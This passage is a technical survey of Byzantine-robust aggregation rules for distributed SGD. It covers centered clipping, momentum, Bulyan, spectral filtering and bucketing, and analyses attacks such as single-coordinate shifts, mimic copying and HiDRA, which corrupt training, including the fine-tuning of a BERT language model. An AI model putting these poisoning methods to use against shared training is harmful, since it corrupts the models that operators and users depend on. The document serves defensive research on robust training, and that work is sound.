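The new proof requires a rule whose expected squared error is at most a constant times δ times the expected squared distance between two honest vectors. The error must therefore be zero when there are no Byzantine workers, which rules out Krum and both kinds of median.

Karimireddy and colleagues showed that these rules can fail badly even without an attack. They used a version of MNIST in which half of the images belonged to one digit class, a quarter to a second, and so on. All 16 workers were honest and computed each gradient from a single image. Krum and the two medians kept choosing gradients from the two most common classes, and accuracy stopped at 75%, the share of images in those classes. The trimmed mean did not have this problem.

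Their own rule, centered clipping, starts from a reference vector v, normally the previous round's output. The server subtracts v from each received vector and shortens any difference longer than a chosen radius τ to length τ. It then adds the average of these differences to v. In the seven-worker example, take v = 0.9 and τ = 0.5, and let both attackers send 10. The honest differences are 0.1, 0, 0.2, −0.1 and 0.3, and each attacker's difference is clipped from 9.1 to 0.5. The average is 0.21, so the output is 1.11, while plain averaging would give 3.57.

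The f attackers' vectors can contribute at most fτ/n to the change in v, however far away they are. The rule takes O(nd) time, much less than Krum's O(n²d), and one pass is often enough in practice.

The formal guarantee is weak. It holds only if at most 10% of the workers are Byzantine, and its constant is 4,000. At 10%, it bounds the squared error by 800s² plus a term for the starting point, whereas a randomly chosen honest gradient has an expected squared error of only s². Karimireddy and colleagues say they did not try to optimise the constants. The result shows that the error shrinks with the noise and with the Byzantine fraction δ, but not that the output is accurate at any realistic noise level. Momentum reduces the noise enough for such a bound to be useful.

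Karimireddy and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers and batches of 32. Five workers were Byzantine in most tests, and 11 were in the test of reversed gradients. Momentum generally improved every aggregation rule, especially against the two 2019 attacks. Centered clipping performed best in almost all tests and nearly matched training without attackers.

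### Resilient averaging of momentums

Farhadkhani and colleagues objected that centered clipping needs advance knowledge of the noise and a good starting vector. They proved that training converges with other rules combined with momentum, for any f below n/2. The rule only needs a finite resilience coefficient λ, which the Krum variant, the medians, the trimmed mean and minimum-diameter averaging have.

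Their proof tracks two quantities. One is the distance between each honest worker's momentum and the honest average, which limits how much attackers can hide. The other is the distance between that average and the true gradient. A larger β reduces the first and increases the second, so the proof combines the loss with the squared second distance and shows that the total falls. With uniform data, the expected squared gradient length is at most of order

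√(s²/T · (1/(n − f) + λ²(n − f))).

The second term depends heavily on the rule. For 39 workers, one of them Byzantine, it is 0.1 for minimum-diameter averaging, 4 for the trimmed mean on a large model and 154 for the Krum variant, while the first term is 0.03. Farhadkhani and colleagues write that, with very few Byzantine workers, all rules of the trimmed-mean type speed up as n grows, as ordinary SGD does. This follows from the formula for minimum-diameter averaging, but not for the trimmed mean on a large model, where the second term is 4f² regardless of n. Like the λ values, these terms are upper bounds.

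The experiments consisted of 7,560 runs on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with four kinds of attack. In the main comparison, five of 15 workers were Byzantine on MNIST and five of 25 on CIFAR-10. With momentum at β = 0.99, the rules that satisfy the condition consistently reached about the same accuracy as training without attackers. Without momentum, they could fail badly, especially against the small constant shift. One rule that compares vectors by their lengths, and does not satisfy the condition, did equally badly on CIFAR-10 with and without momentum.

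With β = 0.99, centered clipping resisted the small shift but did much worse when Byzantine workers trained on false labels. It performed well with β = 0.9. The radius τ may explain the difference, since Karimireddy and colleagues say it should shrink along with the noise as β increases. The two sets of experiments disagree, which suggests that the rule needs more careful tuning than the first set implied.

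### Which part of the error disappears

Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, analysed training with and without momentum under the same assumptions. They use (f, κ)-robustness, which bounds a rule's squared error by κ times the spread of the honest vectors. If all honest workers draw on the same data, their bounds on the average squared gradient length after T steps are, up to constants:

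| Vectors sent | Part that shrinks with T | Part that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | (Δ₀ + s²)/√T | κs² |
| Momentums | (Δ₀ + (1 + κ)s²)/√T | none |

Here Δ₀ is the initial loss minus its minimum, and s² bounds the noise variance. With momentum, a less accurate rule makes training slower, but the error caused by noise still vanishes in the end. (When workers hold different data, a separate error remains with or without momentum.)

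Ruan and colleagues also proved that, without momentum, the κs² term cannot be removed from the analysis. Their proof constructs a rule that makes the largest error κ allows, always in a harmful direction. Krum or the trimmed mean may do better than this artificial rule. The lower bound of Karimireddy and colleagues is smaller, of order δs², but it holds for every rule without memory.

The noise error vanishes completely only if β approaches 1 as the run gets longer. The 2026 theorem sets 1 − β = 32Lγ and makes the learning rate γ proportional to 1/√T. For a million steps, the largest learning rate it allows gives β = 0.999. If an operator keeps β at 0.99 for runs of any length, the variance formula should apply instead, leaving an error of about κs²/199. This is much smaller than κs², but more steps will not remove it.

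Ruan and colleagues isolated the effect of noise by training a small network on MNIST with 17 honest workers, nearly uniform data and one image per batch. The robust rules did much worse than averaging without momentum, but came close to matching it when momentum was added. The tests with Byzantine workers, four out of 17, gave workers dissimilar data, so they do not test the prediction that attacks on uniform data leave no lasting error. Momentum also reduced the error in those tests, on MNIST and with ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, but a gap remained.

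These experiments all use small image classifiers, and the GPT model that Bolatov and colleagues trained was tiny. Optimizers for large models add another difficulty because they do not simply subtract the gradient. Muon, for example, treats each layer's weights as a matrix. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) applies a robust rule to workers' momentums, and Muon then turns the result into a step. Muon's progress depends on the error's nuclear norm, which is the sum of its singular values. The proof bounds the noise by its ordinary length and then converts this into a bound on the nuclear norm. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the nuclear norm can be up to 64 times the ordinary length, so an error that looks small to the aggregation rule can have a much larger effect on the optimizer.

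## How the attacker's room grows with the number of parameters

The distance between two gradients measures their total difference, so a slight difference on every coordinate can produce the same distance as an enormous difference on one. El Mhamdi and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that attackers can exploit this against any rule that compares distances. Because honest gradients differ a little on every coordinate, a false gradient can match them on almost all coordinates, differ hugely on one, and still be no farther from them than they are from each other.

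### A large error in one coordinate

Suppose honest gradients have standard deviation σ in each of d coordinates. Two honest gradients are then typically √(2d)·σ apart. The attackers start from the average of the honest gradients, which is about √d·σ from each honest gradient, and add γ to one coordinate. The squared distance from an honest gradient becomes dσ² + γ². As long as γ is below √d·σ, this is less than 2dσ², the typical squared distance between two honest gradients.

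| | d = 10⁴ | d = 10¹² |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between two honest gradients | 141σ | 1,410,000σ |
| Distance from an honest gradient to the average | 100σ | 1,000,000σ |
| Largest hidden change to one coordinate | 100σ | 1,000,000σ |

Krum leaves attackers even more room, because identical false vectors count as neighbours at distance zero. With n = 2f + 3, the minimum number of workers for Krum, each score is the sum of f + 1 distances. If all f attackers send the same false vector, only two of the distances in its score are above zero. This raises the limit on γ to about √f·√d·σ, or more than 4,000σ for 18 attackers and a million parameters. As in the attack by Baruch and colleagues, the attackers can estimate the average from their own data.

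If σ is 0.001 and the learning rate is 0.1, noise normally moves a parameter by about 0.0001 per step. An attacker with a margin of √d·σ can move one parameter by 0.01 per step when d is 10⁴ and by 100 when d is 10¹². This comparison assumes that σ stays the same as the model grows. If the total noise s stays the same instead, the largest hidden change is about s for a model of any size, and only its ratio to the normal variation in that coordinate grows like √d. Adam would also weaken the attack, because it divides each coordinate by its recent size, which includes the false values.

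Using a different measure of distance only changes which attack works best. If the rule measures distance by the largest difference in any coordinate, a single huge error stands out, but the attackers can shift every coordinate at once by nearly the largest difference without increasing the distance.

### Convergence to a useless model

El Mhamdi and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST with a network of about 80,000 parameters, and on CIFAR-10 with one of about a million. They compared Krum, minimum-diameter averaging and the medoid, the received vector with the smallest total distance to the others.

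On MNIST, Krum and the medoid were tested with 27 Byzantine workers and 30 honest ones. Minimum-diameter averaging, which is too slow for so many workers, was tested with five Byzantine workers and six honest ones. The attack lasted for only the first 50 of 1,000 training rounds (which the paper calls epochs). With Krum and the medoid, the model was still ineffective 950 rounds after the attack ended. Minimum-diameter averaging avoided this outcome.

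On CIFAR-10, Krum and the medoid were tested with 21 honest workers and 18 Byzantine workers that attacked throughout training. By round 1,000, Krum's accuracy had dropped by 33% and the medoid had failed to produce a useful model. Minimum-diameter averaging, again tested with five attackers among 11 workers, kept its accuracy. All three rules failed when the learning rate was 0.5 instead of 0.1.

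The MNIST result shows why convergence is too weak a goal. The 2017 theorem allows training to end on a plateau where the model is useless. A short attack can push the parameters onto such a plateau, and honest gradients may then be too small or too poorly directed to bring them back. The published curves show accuracy, not gradient length, so they do not establish that training had reached a stationary point. They do show that the model had not recovered after hundreds of rounds without an attack.

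The conditions favoured the attackers, who made up nearly half of the workers. When only nine of 39 workers were attackers, they still defeated Krum and the medoid on MNIST at a learning rate of 1. At a learning rate of 0.2, both rules withstood the attack, but training was slower.

### Bulyan's two stages

El Mhamdi and colleagues designed Bulyan to remove the single-coordinate weakness. It first selects whole gradients and then combines them one coordinate at a time:

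1. Apply a resilient rule, such as Krum, to the received gradients and set aside the gradient it chooses. Repeat with the remaining gradients until n − 2f have been set aside.
2. In each coordinate, find the median of the selected values and average the n − 4f values closest to it.

Bulyan needs at least 4f + 3 workers, so it selects at least 2f + 3 gradients. At most f of these are Byzantine, so honest values are in the majority in every coordinate. With seven workers, one of them Byzantine, Bulyan selects five gradients and, in each coordinate, averages the three values closest to the median. If the selected values in one coordinate are 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1,000, the median is 1.1 and the output is also 1.1. The average of all five values is about 201.

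With Krum in the first stage, Bulyan takes time of order n²d, the same as Krum alone, because the server computes the distances only once. However, Bulyan tolerates fewer attackers. With 39 workers, Krum can withstand 18 attackers but Bulyan only nine, and with f = 9 each coordinate of Bulyan's output is an average of just three values.

In tests with 30 honest and 9 Byzantine workers, Bulyan reached the same accuracy as averaging the honest gradients, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Without an attack, it learned nearly as fast as averaging when each worker's batch had at least 24 images on MNIST or 36 on CIFAR-10.

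### What the division by √d assumes

El Mhamdi and colleagues claim that, in any coordinate, Bulyan's output differs from an honest value by order s/√d on average. They bound each value that Bulyan averages between honest values. They then take the difference between whole honest gradients, which is of order s, and divide it by √d to get the difference in one coordinate.

That division is valid only if the noise is about equally large in every coordinate. If one coordinate accounts for half of the total variance, honest values there typically differ by about s, and attackers can move Bulyan's output by a similar amount. The argument instead supports a limit of order σᵢ, the standard deviation in coordinate i, multiplied by a factor that depends on n and f. The factor matters because the honest values that bound a false one may be extreme rather than typical.

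The first stage has a smaller problem. Only 2f + 1 gradients remain when Krum makes its last selection, but Krum's 2017 proof requires at least 2f + 3.

Even where the noise is uniform, small errors in all coordinates add up. An error of s/√d in each of d coordinates gives a vector of length

√(d · s²/d) = s.

With s = 1 and a trillion parameters, the output could be wrong by only a millionth in each coordinate and still have a total error of 1, about as large as the error that attackers could have put into a single coordinate without Bulyan. Bulyan therefore stops them from concentrating the error on one parameter, but it does not make the total error shrink as d grows. The small constant shift of Baruch and colleagues uses this remaining room, which helps to explain why it roughly halved the accuracy of a model trained with Bulyan.

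### False numbers in every vector

In the generalised threat model of *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD*, attackers can also spread false values across the workers. A rule has dimensional resilience if it still meets the two (α, f) conditions when at most f of the values in each coordinate are false.

Krum and other rules that return one of their inputs cannot have this property. With 20 workers, an attacker can corrupt worker 1's value in coordinate 1, worker 2's value in coordinate 2, and so on. Every vector then contains a false number, although 95% of the values in each of those coordinates are honest. Whichever vector the rule returns, one of its entries can be as large as the attacker likes. Multi-Krum fails too, because it averages whole vectors. The attack needs only 20 false numbers whether the model has a thousand parameters or a trillion, so the share of data that must be false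 shrinks as the model grows.

Rules that work one coordinate at a time, such as the median and the trimmed mean, can have the property. Bulyan's second stage also keeps its output within the honest range here, because each coordinate has at least 2f + 3 selected values, of which at most f are false.

In *Phocas*, Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018) restated dimensional resilience as a bound on the expected squared error. For the trimmed mean with 39 workers and nine false values per coordinate, their bound is 1.4s². They also tested scattered errors, which might arise in communication hardware. In each of the first 1,000 coordinates of an MNIST model, they flipped four bits in one of the 20 workers' numbers. Krum and Multi-Krum failed, even when set to tolerate eight Byzantine workers. The trimmed mean withstood the errors, as did Phocas, which averages the values closest to the trimmed mean in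 each coordinate.

In another of their tests, six of the 20 workers sent the sum of the honest gradients, reversed and multiplied by 10²⁰, and training with the trimmed mean converged to a bad solution. Trimming can remove the huge values at one end of each coordinate's range, but it also removes equally many honest values from the other end, the ones that point most strongly in the right direction. What remains has a slight bias towards the attackers in every coordinate, and these biases add up across coordinates.

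### Errors of order √d

Robust statistics, which studies how to estimate averages from partly corrupt data, measures noise along one direction at a time. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the honest gradients. Its largest eigenvalue, ‖Σ‖, is the variance of those gradients along the direction in which they vary most, while s² is the sum of their variances along all d perpendicular directions. If the noise has the same variance σ² in every direction, ‖Σ‖ is σ² and s² is dσ².

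*Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* (Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena, 2023) explains how coordinate-wise rules can have an error about √d times that of the best possible rules, where d is the number of coordinates. If a fraction ε of the vectors is corrupt, the attackers can shift the output of a coordinate-wise rule by about √ε·σ in each coordinate, for a total of √(εd)·σ. The best possible rules have an error of order √ε·σ, whatever the value of d. With 10% corrupt vectors and a trillion parameters, the error is about 316,000σ for coordinate-wise rules and 0.3σ for the best possible rules, ignoring constants.

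The (f, κ) criterion hides this difference because it compares the error with s, which already contains the factor √d. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2026) notes that the criterion obscures how the error depends on dimension. Two rules can therefore have the same κ even though one is far more accurate when the noise is spread over many directions.

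The geometric median has a similar weakness, although it does not treat coordinates separately. In high dimension, honest gradients can be nearly perpendicular to one another, so their equal pulls on the median largely cancel, while colluding attackers all pull in the same direction.

Hoang (2024), in *The poison of dimensionality*, analyzed linear and logistic regression trained on H honest examples and P poisoned ones, using the geometric median of their gradients. If the model has at least 169·H²/P² parameters, the poisoners can almost certainly make any model they choose a point where training stops. When P is 1% of H, the threshold is about 1.7 million parameters. The theorem assumes that honest inputs point equally often in every direction and that poisoners choose their inputs freely. At 1.7 million parameters, it also requires about 150 billion honest examples. Hoang extends the argument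 to neural networks only informally. Earlier impossibility results for very large models apply especially when honest workers hold different data.

### Filtering along the direction of greatest variance

A filter can remove the factor of √d by looking for the direction in which the attackers stand out. Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, describe the standard procedure:

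1. Compute the average of the vectors and the direction in which they vary most.
2. If the variance in that direction is below a threshold, return the average.
3. Otherwise, measure how far each vector lies from the average in that direction. Remove each vector with a probability proportional to this distance, so that the farthest one is always removed.
4. Repeat with the remaining vectors, up to 2εn times.

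To shift the average by δ, a fraction ε of the vectors must lie about δ/ε away from the rest. This adds about δ²/ε to the variance in that direction. For example, if 1% of the vectors are corrupt, they must lie about 100 away to shift the average by 1, which raises the variance by about 100. So once the variance is below the threshold in every direction, the corrupt vectors can't be shifting the average by much.

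The filter can also detect an attack that shifts every coordinate slightly. A shift of σ in each of 10,000 coordinates has length 100σ. Along the direction of the shift, the false vectors lie 100σ from the honest average, while honest vectors typically lie only σ away.

However, this advantage depends on having many vectors. Lee and colleagues state their guarantee in terms of the largest variance of the received honest vectors along any direction. Thirty vectors can vary in at most 29 perpendicular directions, so the largest variance is at least about s²/30, even in a model with a trillion parameters. A guarantee proportional to the square root of that variance can therefore be at most about √30, or 5.5, times better than one proportional to s. To gain a factor of √d, the server would need about as many workers as the model has parameters.

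With few workers, the threshold is hard to choose. If nine of 39 workers shift every coordinate by one standard deviation, and the honest noise is equal in all directions, the shift produces a variance about 5.3 times the largest honest variance. Lee and colleagues give a threshold range of about 4.5 to 9 times the honest variance, so a filter set near the top of that range would let the attack through.

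### The cost of filtering and the attack on split vectors

A direct implementation computes the covariance matrix, which has d² entries, or a trillion for a model with a million parameters. Finding its largest eigenvalue exactly takes time of order d³. *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (2025) calls such filters impractical in high dimension because their memory and computation grow as d².

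Practical versions avoid the full matrix by cutting each vector into chunks, often of 1,000 coordinates, and filtering each chunk separately. HiDRA, an attack designed by Choudhary and colleagues, introduces nearly the largest error the filter allows in every chunk. The errors in different chunks are perpendicular, so the length of the total error grows with the square root of the number of chunks. With chunks of 1,000 coordinates, the total error is about 32 times the error in one chunk for a million parameters, and about 32,000 times for a trillion.

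In several of the HiDRA experiments with 20% corrupt vectors, the attack reduced accuracy from over 80% to below 10%. Earlier attacks had lowered it by less than 5% in the same setting. HiDRA's attackers know the filter and its threshold, which is a strong assumption but the usual one for a Byzantine guarantee.

Choudhary and colleagues call the computational bottleneck fundamental. They proved that, for certain inputs, a fast aggregator with an error independent of d would also give a fast way to approximate the direction of greatest variance. But when there are few workers, the server can find this direction quickly. The direction is a weighted sum of the received vectors' differences from their average, and the server can calculate the weights from an n × n table of inner products. This takes order n²d time, as Krum does. HiDRA's success is therefore strong evidence against splitting vectors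 into chunks, but not against filtering whole vectors in a small cluster.

### A filter in nearly linear time

Lee and colleagues introduced RandEigen, a filter whose running time is proportional to nd, apart from logarithmic factors. It multiplies each vector by a random matrix that shortens it to about 100·ln(d) numbers, or about 2,800 for a trillion parameters, while approximately preserving distances. It then looks for the direction of greatest variance among the short vectors and uses it to choose which full vectors to remove. It stops when the largest variance barely changes between rounds, so the operator does not need clean data to set a threshold.

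The proof assumes that at most one vector in twelve is corrupt and that the clean vectors satisfy a stability condition, which limits how far removing some of them can move their average. It bounds the expected error by √20·(2/ε + 2) times the largest honest standard deviation. This factor is about 116 when ε is one in twelve and about 900 when ε is 1%, so the guarantee becomes weaker as the share of attackers falls. The largest standard deviation among m honest vectors is at least about s/√m, where s is roughly the error of a randomly chosen honest gradient. Even with the factor of 116, the bound therefore guarantees an error below s only with more than about 13,500 honest workers. The bound does not depend on d, but it is far too loose to be useful for an ordinary cluster.

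The experiments are more encouraging. Lee and colleagues trained image classifiers with about 262,000 parameters and fine-tuned BERT, a language model with about 134 million. The image tests had 100 workers and the BERT tests had 20. With 20% of the workers using HiDRA, the results were:

| Aggregation | MNIST accuracy | BERT accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| RandEigen | 93.4% | 92.7% |
| Chunked filtering | 9.8% | 43.7% |
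| No-Regret, another chunked method | 10.0% | 47.1% |
| Averaging | 10.0% | 44.8% |

Without an attack, RandEigen lowered accuracy by at most about two percentage points. It took 2 to 3 seconds per aggregation for the image classifiers, compared with more than 30 seconds for the chunked methods. For BERT it took less than 2 seconds, although 20 copies of BERT's parameters contain about 100 times as many numbers as 100 copies of an image classifier's. If the running time is proportional to nd, aggregating every BERT parameter should have taken much longer, so the test may have covered only part of the model.

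The nearly linear running time is also less of an advantage when there are few workers. For BERT, a straightforward random projection takes about 1,900 multiplications per received number, while calculating all the inner products among 20 workers takes about ten. By this count, the projection takes fewer multiplications only when there are several thousand workers.

HiDRA targets chunks and fixed thresholds. RandEigen uses neither, so HiDRA's failure against RandEigen does not show how RandEigen would fare against an attack designed for its stopping rule. Lee and colleagues also warn that some attacks might succeed without biasing any single step much.

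## What happens when workers hold different data

Larger batches and momentum reduce the gradient noise that can conceal attacks, but honest workers that hold different data send different gradients even without noise. A children's hospital's gradients will keep differing from a geriatric clinic's, however many records are in each batch. Researchers call these lasting differences between honest workers' expected gradients heterogeneity. These differences can also conceal attacks, and averaging over time does not remove them.

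### Two groups of honest workers

Suppose seven honest workers train a model with one parameter, and each computes the exact gradient on its own data. Five send 0 and two send 1. The mean is 2/7, so the parameter should decrease. But the server uses Krum with f = 2 to guard against up to two Byzantine workers, and Krum scores each vector by its distances to its three nearest neighbours. Each 0 has three other zeros as its nearest neighbours, so its score is 0. Each 1 has one neighbour at distance zero and two at distance one, so its score is 2. Krum therefore returns 0 and the parameter does not change. The workers then send the same gradients in every later round, so the data held by two honest workers never affect the model.

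The (α, f) criterion assumes that all honest vectors come from one distribution, whose mean is the true gradient g. Here there are two distributions. If g is the mean over all seven workers, Krum fails condition (i) for every α, because the inner product of its output with g is zero. The noise condition still holds for any η, since each worker's own noise s is zero and so η · s < ‖g‖. The proof fails because it compares Krum's output with an average of nearby honest vectors and assumes that this average has expected value g. Here the average is taken over five zeros, so it is 0, and larger batches will not move it towards 2/7.

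Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, found the same effect in real training. They made each digit class in MNIST rarer than the one before and gave 20 honest workers different classes. Averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, Krum 89.9%, the geometric median 82.6% and the coordinate-wise median 80.4%. The weaker models had learned only the two or three most common digits. With similar data on every worker, all three rules reached about 98%. Larger batches fix a similar failure that single-image batches can cause, but they do not make the workers' gradients more alike when workers hold different data.

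The same researchers designed an attack, called mimic, in which all Byzantine workers copy one honest worker. The server cannot filter out the copies without also filtering out the original. Suppose three honest workers send 0 and two send 1, so their mean is 0.4. If two attackers copy a 0, Krum and the median both return 0, and if they copy a 1, both return 1. The attackers can therefore decide which group's data the model learns from while sending only values that an honest worker also sent.

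### Measuring the differences

When honest workers hold different data, a guarantee needs a limit on how much their gradients can differ. Early work assumed a fixed limit that holds for all parameter values. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues show in *Robust Distributed Learning* that this assumption fails even for fitting a straight line. Suppose one worker's loss is ½w² and the other's is constant because its only example gives no information about w. Their gradients are w and 0, so each differs from the average by |w|/2, which grows without limit as w grows.

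They therefore use a condition called (G, B)-gradient dissimilarity. Let gᵢ be honest worker i's expected gradient and g the average of these over the honest workers. The condition requires that, for all parameter values,

average of ‖gᵢ − g‖² over honest workers ≤ G² + B²‖g‖².

The number G limits the differences that remain where g is zero, and B limits how fast they grow with the length of g. The line-fitting example satisfies the condition with G = 0 and B = 1, because both gradients differ from their average by the length of that average. In the two-group example, if the two gradients stay a distance of one apart at every parameter value, B can be zero and G² is 10/49.

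A separate condition, (f, κ)-robustness, describes the accuracy of the aggregation rule. It requires the squared distance from the output F to the mean of any n − f received vectors to be at most κ times those vectors' average squared distance from that mean. In the two-group example, this average is zero for the five workers that send 0, so the output must be exactly 0. Every (2, κ)-robust rule therefore ignores the two workers that send 1, whatever its κ.

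The same example gives the smallest possible κ. Take three zeros and the two ones instead. Their mean is 2/5 and their average squared distance from it is 0.24. The output is 0, so its squared error is 0.16, and κ must be at least 0.16/0.24 = 2/3. With n workers instead of seven, the same calculation gives the bound that *Fixing by Mixing* states for all rules:

κ ≥ f/(n − 2f).

For 39 workers, nine of them Byzantine, this is 0.43.

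Ruan and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Yang and others that, even when no worker attacks, the squared error of an (f, κ)-robust rule can be f/(n − f) times the workers' spread. In the two-group example, the squared error is 4/49 and the spread is 10/49, a ratio of 2/5. An operator who sets f too high as a precaution therefore loses accuracy on unusual data.

### Fewer than half may already be too many

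When workers hold identical data, an honest majority is enough to solve the problem. A smaller share of Byzantine workers can make it unsolvable when the data differ, because some honest workers' data may contain little information about a parameter.

When workers hold different data, a single Byzantine worker among three can make it impossible to identify the honest solution. Suppose worker 1 has the loss ½(w − z)², worker 2 has a constant loss, and worker 3 has the loss ½w². One of them is Byzantine but sends the gradients of the loss given here. If worker 3 is Byzantine, the honest workers' average loss is minimized at z. If worker 1 is Byzantine, it is minimized at 0. The server receives the same gradients in both cases, so it cannot determine which solution is right, and its error can be arbitrarily large because z can be any number. In either case, the two honest workers satisfy the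 dissimilarity condition with G = 0 and B = 1.

Allouah and colleagues prove a general result with a similar construction. No algorithm can guarantee a bounded error unless

f/n < 1/(2 + B²).

They call this limit the breakdown point. It is one half for B = 0, one third for B = 1 and one quarter for B² = 2. Below it, some error still remains. For the class of problems they study, the squared length of the honest gradient at the algorithm's output can be at least

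¼ · f/(n − (2 + B²)f) · G².

With 39 workers, nine of them Byzantine, this is 0.11G² if B = 0 and 0.75G² if B² = 2. If ten of the 39 were Byzantine, the second case would be beyond the breakdown point. The limit comes from the information available to the server, so more computation, more rounds or a better rule will not lower it.

These are worst cases over all problems with given G and B, and B can be large. For convex losses, Allouah and colleagues show that the condition always holds with B² = 2L/μ − 1, where L is the largest curvature of any worker's loss and μ measures how steeply the average loss rises from its minimum. If L is ten times μ, then B² = 19 and the breakdown point is one in 21. A smaller B may also be valid for the same problem, which would make the true limit less severe.

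Their experiment on MNIST suggests that the effect is real. Ten honest workers each held images of a single digit and trained a simple linear classifier, while between one and nine attackers reversed their gradients. All four aggregation rules tested failed once more than a quarter of the workers were Byzantine, which is well short of one half, as the theory predicts. But the experiment tested only these rules against one attack, and another algorithm might have tolerated a larger share of attackers.

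The remaining error can be avoided in one case, when G is zero. Honest workers' gradients may then differ during training, but they are all zero at the same solution. This happens when a model has enough parameters to fit every honest worker's data perfectly. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training can then reach the exact solution despite Byzantine workers if B² is below 1/(60cδ), where δ is the Byzantine fraction and c is a constant of the aggregation rule. Even with c = 1 and 10% Byzantine workers, B² would have to be below 0.17, so the honest gradients must be very similar throughout training.

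### The remaining error as a second noise condition

A 2026 analysis by Gaucher and colleagues connects these results to ordinary optimization. Combining (f, κ)-robustness with the dissimilarity condition limits the error of each aggregated gradient, when workers compute their exact gradients:

‖F − g‖² ≤ κG² + κB²‖g‖².

The server is then doing gradient descent with slightly wrong gradients, a problem that mathematicians have studied for years. At a suitable learning rate, a step lowers the loss whenever the error is shorter than the gradient. Progress is therefore guaranteed as long as κB² is below 1 and

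‖g‖² > κG²/(1 − κB²).

This has the same form as the noise condition, with G in place of s. If G is zero, the output lies in a ball around g with radius B√κ · ‖g‖, which is the ball from Krum's proof with sin α = B√κ. However, an operator can reduce s with larger batches or momentum, whereas G depends on which workers hold which data.

Allouah and colleagues had already proved that robust gradient descent reaches this level of error. With the smallest possible κ, the error is within a factor of four of their lower limit. In 2026, Ruan and colleagues showed that the formula also gives the right order of error for less accurate rules. For every κ with κB² < 1, they constructed a problem and a rule for which an error of this order remains however long training continues. The rule is artificial, as in their result on noise, so practical rules may do better.

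Another experiment tested heterogeneity separately from noise. Seventeen honest workers with very different data trained a small network on MNIST, using batches of 64 images. Worker momentum made almost no difference, and robust rules still performed noticeably worse than averaging.

Treating the problem as descent with inexact gradients also allows faster methods. Ordinary gradient descent takes a number of rounds proportional to L/μ, while the accelerated method of Gaucher and colleagues takes a number proportional to √(L/μ), which is roughly ten times fewer rounds if L/μ is 100. But the accelerated method needs more accurate gradients. In the worst case it tolerates a Byzantine fraction of order (μ/L)^1.5 instead of μ/L, or about 0.1% instead of 1% here, ignoring constants. Another of their methods saves rounds when the server has its own loss function that resembles the workers' average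 loss. All of this theory assumes a strongly convex average loss, which neural networks do not have.

The same work proposes an aggregation rule closely related to centered clipping, with κ = 2f/(n − 3f). For 39 workers, one of them Byzantine, κ is 0.056, about twice the smallest possible value. With nine Byzantine workers, κ is 1.5, more than three times the smallest value possible in that case.

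### Bucketing

Instead of designing a new rule, the server can make the vectors more alike before it applies an existing one. Karimireddy and colleagues do this by averaging random groups:

1. Shuffle the n received vectors.
2. Divide them into buckets of at most k vectors.
3. Average the vectors in each bucket.
4. Apply a robust rule, such as Krum or the median, to the averages.

Averaging vectors in buckets of k divides the typical squared distance between honest inputs by about k. But one Byzantine vector corrupts the average of its bucket, so the Byzantine share of the inputs can grow by a factor of k.

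In a variant of the two-group example, the server expects at most one attacker and uses the median. Grouping the seven vectors into buckets of two gives three pairs and one single vector. The two ones can fall into these places in 21 ways. In three of them, both ones share a bucket, so the averages are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the median is 0. In the other 18, two buckets have averages above zero and the median is 0.25. The mean output over all shuffles is 0.21, compared with 0 without bucketing and a true mean of 0.29. The two workers' data now affect the output in most rounds. With two attackers among the seven, however, half of the four buckets could be corrupt, and the median would offer no protection.

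Karimireddy and colleagues prove that, with suitable bucket sizes, Krum and the geometric median have an expected squared error proportional to the Byzantine fraction. The proof assumes that fewer than a quarter of the buckets are corrupt for Krum and fewer than half for the geometric median. The geometric median can therefore use buckets of four when 10% of workers are Byzantine.

They tested buckets of two on MNIST, with different data on each worker. In the mimic test, five of 25 workers were Byzantine. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

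| Rule | No attack | No attack, bucketing | Mimic | Mimic, bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 98.8 | 98.7 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 89.9 | 93.3 | 37.3 | 53.2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4 | 95.6 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
| Geometric median | 82.6 | 97.3 | 78.9 | 91.2 |
| Centered clipping | 98.8 | 98.8 | 91.5 | 92.6 |

Bucketing helps most with aggregation rules that discard minority gradients. Centered clipping hardly needs it, because it shortens distant vectors instead of discarding them. Averaging does well under the mimic attack because every vector is still an honest worker's gradient, and the attack only changes their weights in the average. The copied worker's weight rises from one in 20 to six in 25.

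### Nearest-neighbour mixing

Random buckets sometimes turn out badly, and *Fixing by Mixing* replaces them with a deterministic step:

1. For each received vector, find the n − f vectors closest to it, counting the vector itself.
2. Replace the vector with their average.
3. Apply a robust rule to the n mixed vectors.

In the two-group example with f = 1, each vector's group has six members. The group for a worker that sent 0 contains five zeros and a one, which average 0.17. The group for a worker that sent 1 contains two ones and four zeros, which average 0.33. The median of the mixed vectors is 0.17 in every round, while bucketing's output varies randomly and has a higher average of 0.21. With f = 2, the groups have five members, so the zeros mix only with one another and the median is 0, as it is without mixing. Mixing cannot avoid this, because every (2, κ)-robust rule must return 0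 here.

*Fixing by Mixing* proves that the procedure changes a rule's κ to at most

8f/(n − f) · (κ + 1).

The result has the best possible order when f is a small fraction of n. For 39 workers, one of them Byzantine, mixing lowers the bound for the Krum variant from 6.0 to 1.5. With nine Byzantine workers, mixing raises the bound from 8.3 to about 22, so the theory doesn't show that mixing helps there. Like Krum, mixing takes time of order n²d.

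The experiments show a larger benefit than the bounds do. Seventeen workers, four of them Byzantine, trained a small network on MNIST with very different data and worker momentum. The table gives each method's accuracy, in per cent, under the most damaging of five attacks:

| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2 | 36.1 | 70.1 |
| Geometric median | 57.9 | 39.8 | 75.3 |
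| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5 | 42.8 | 75.2 |
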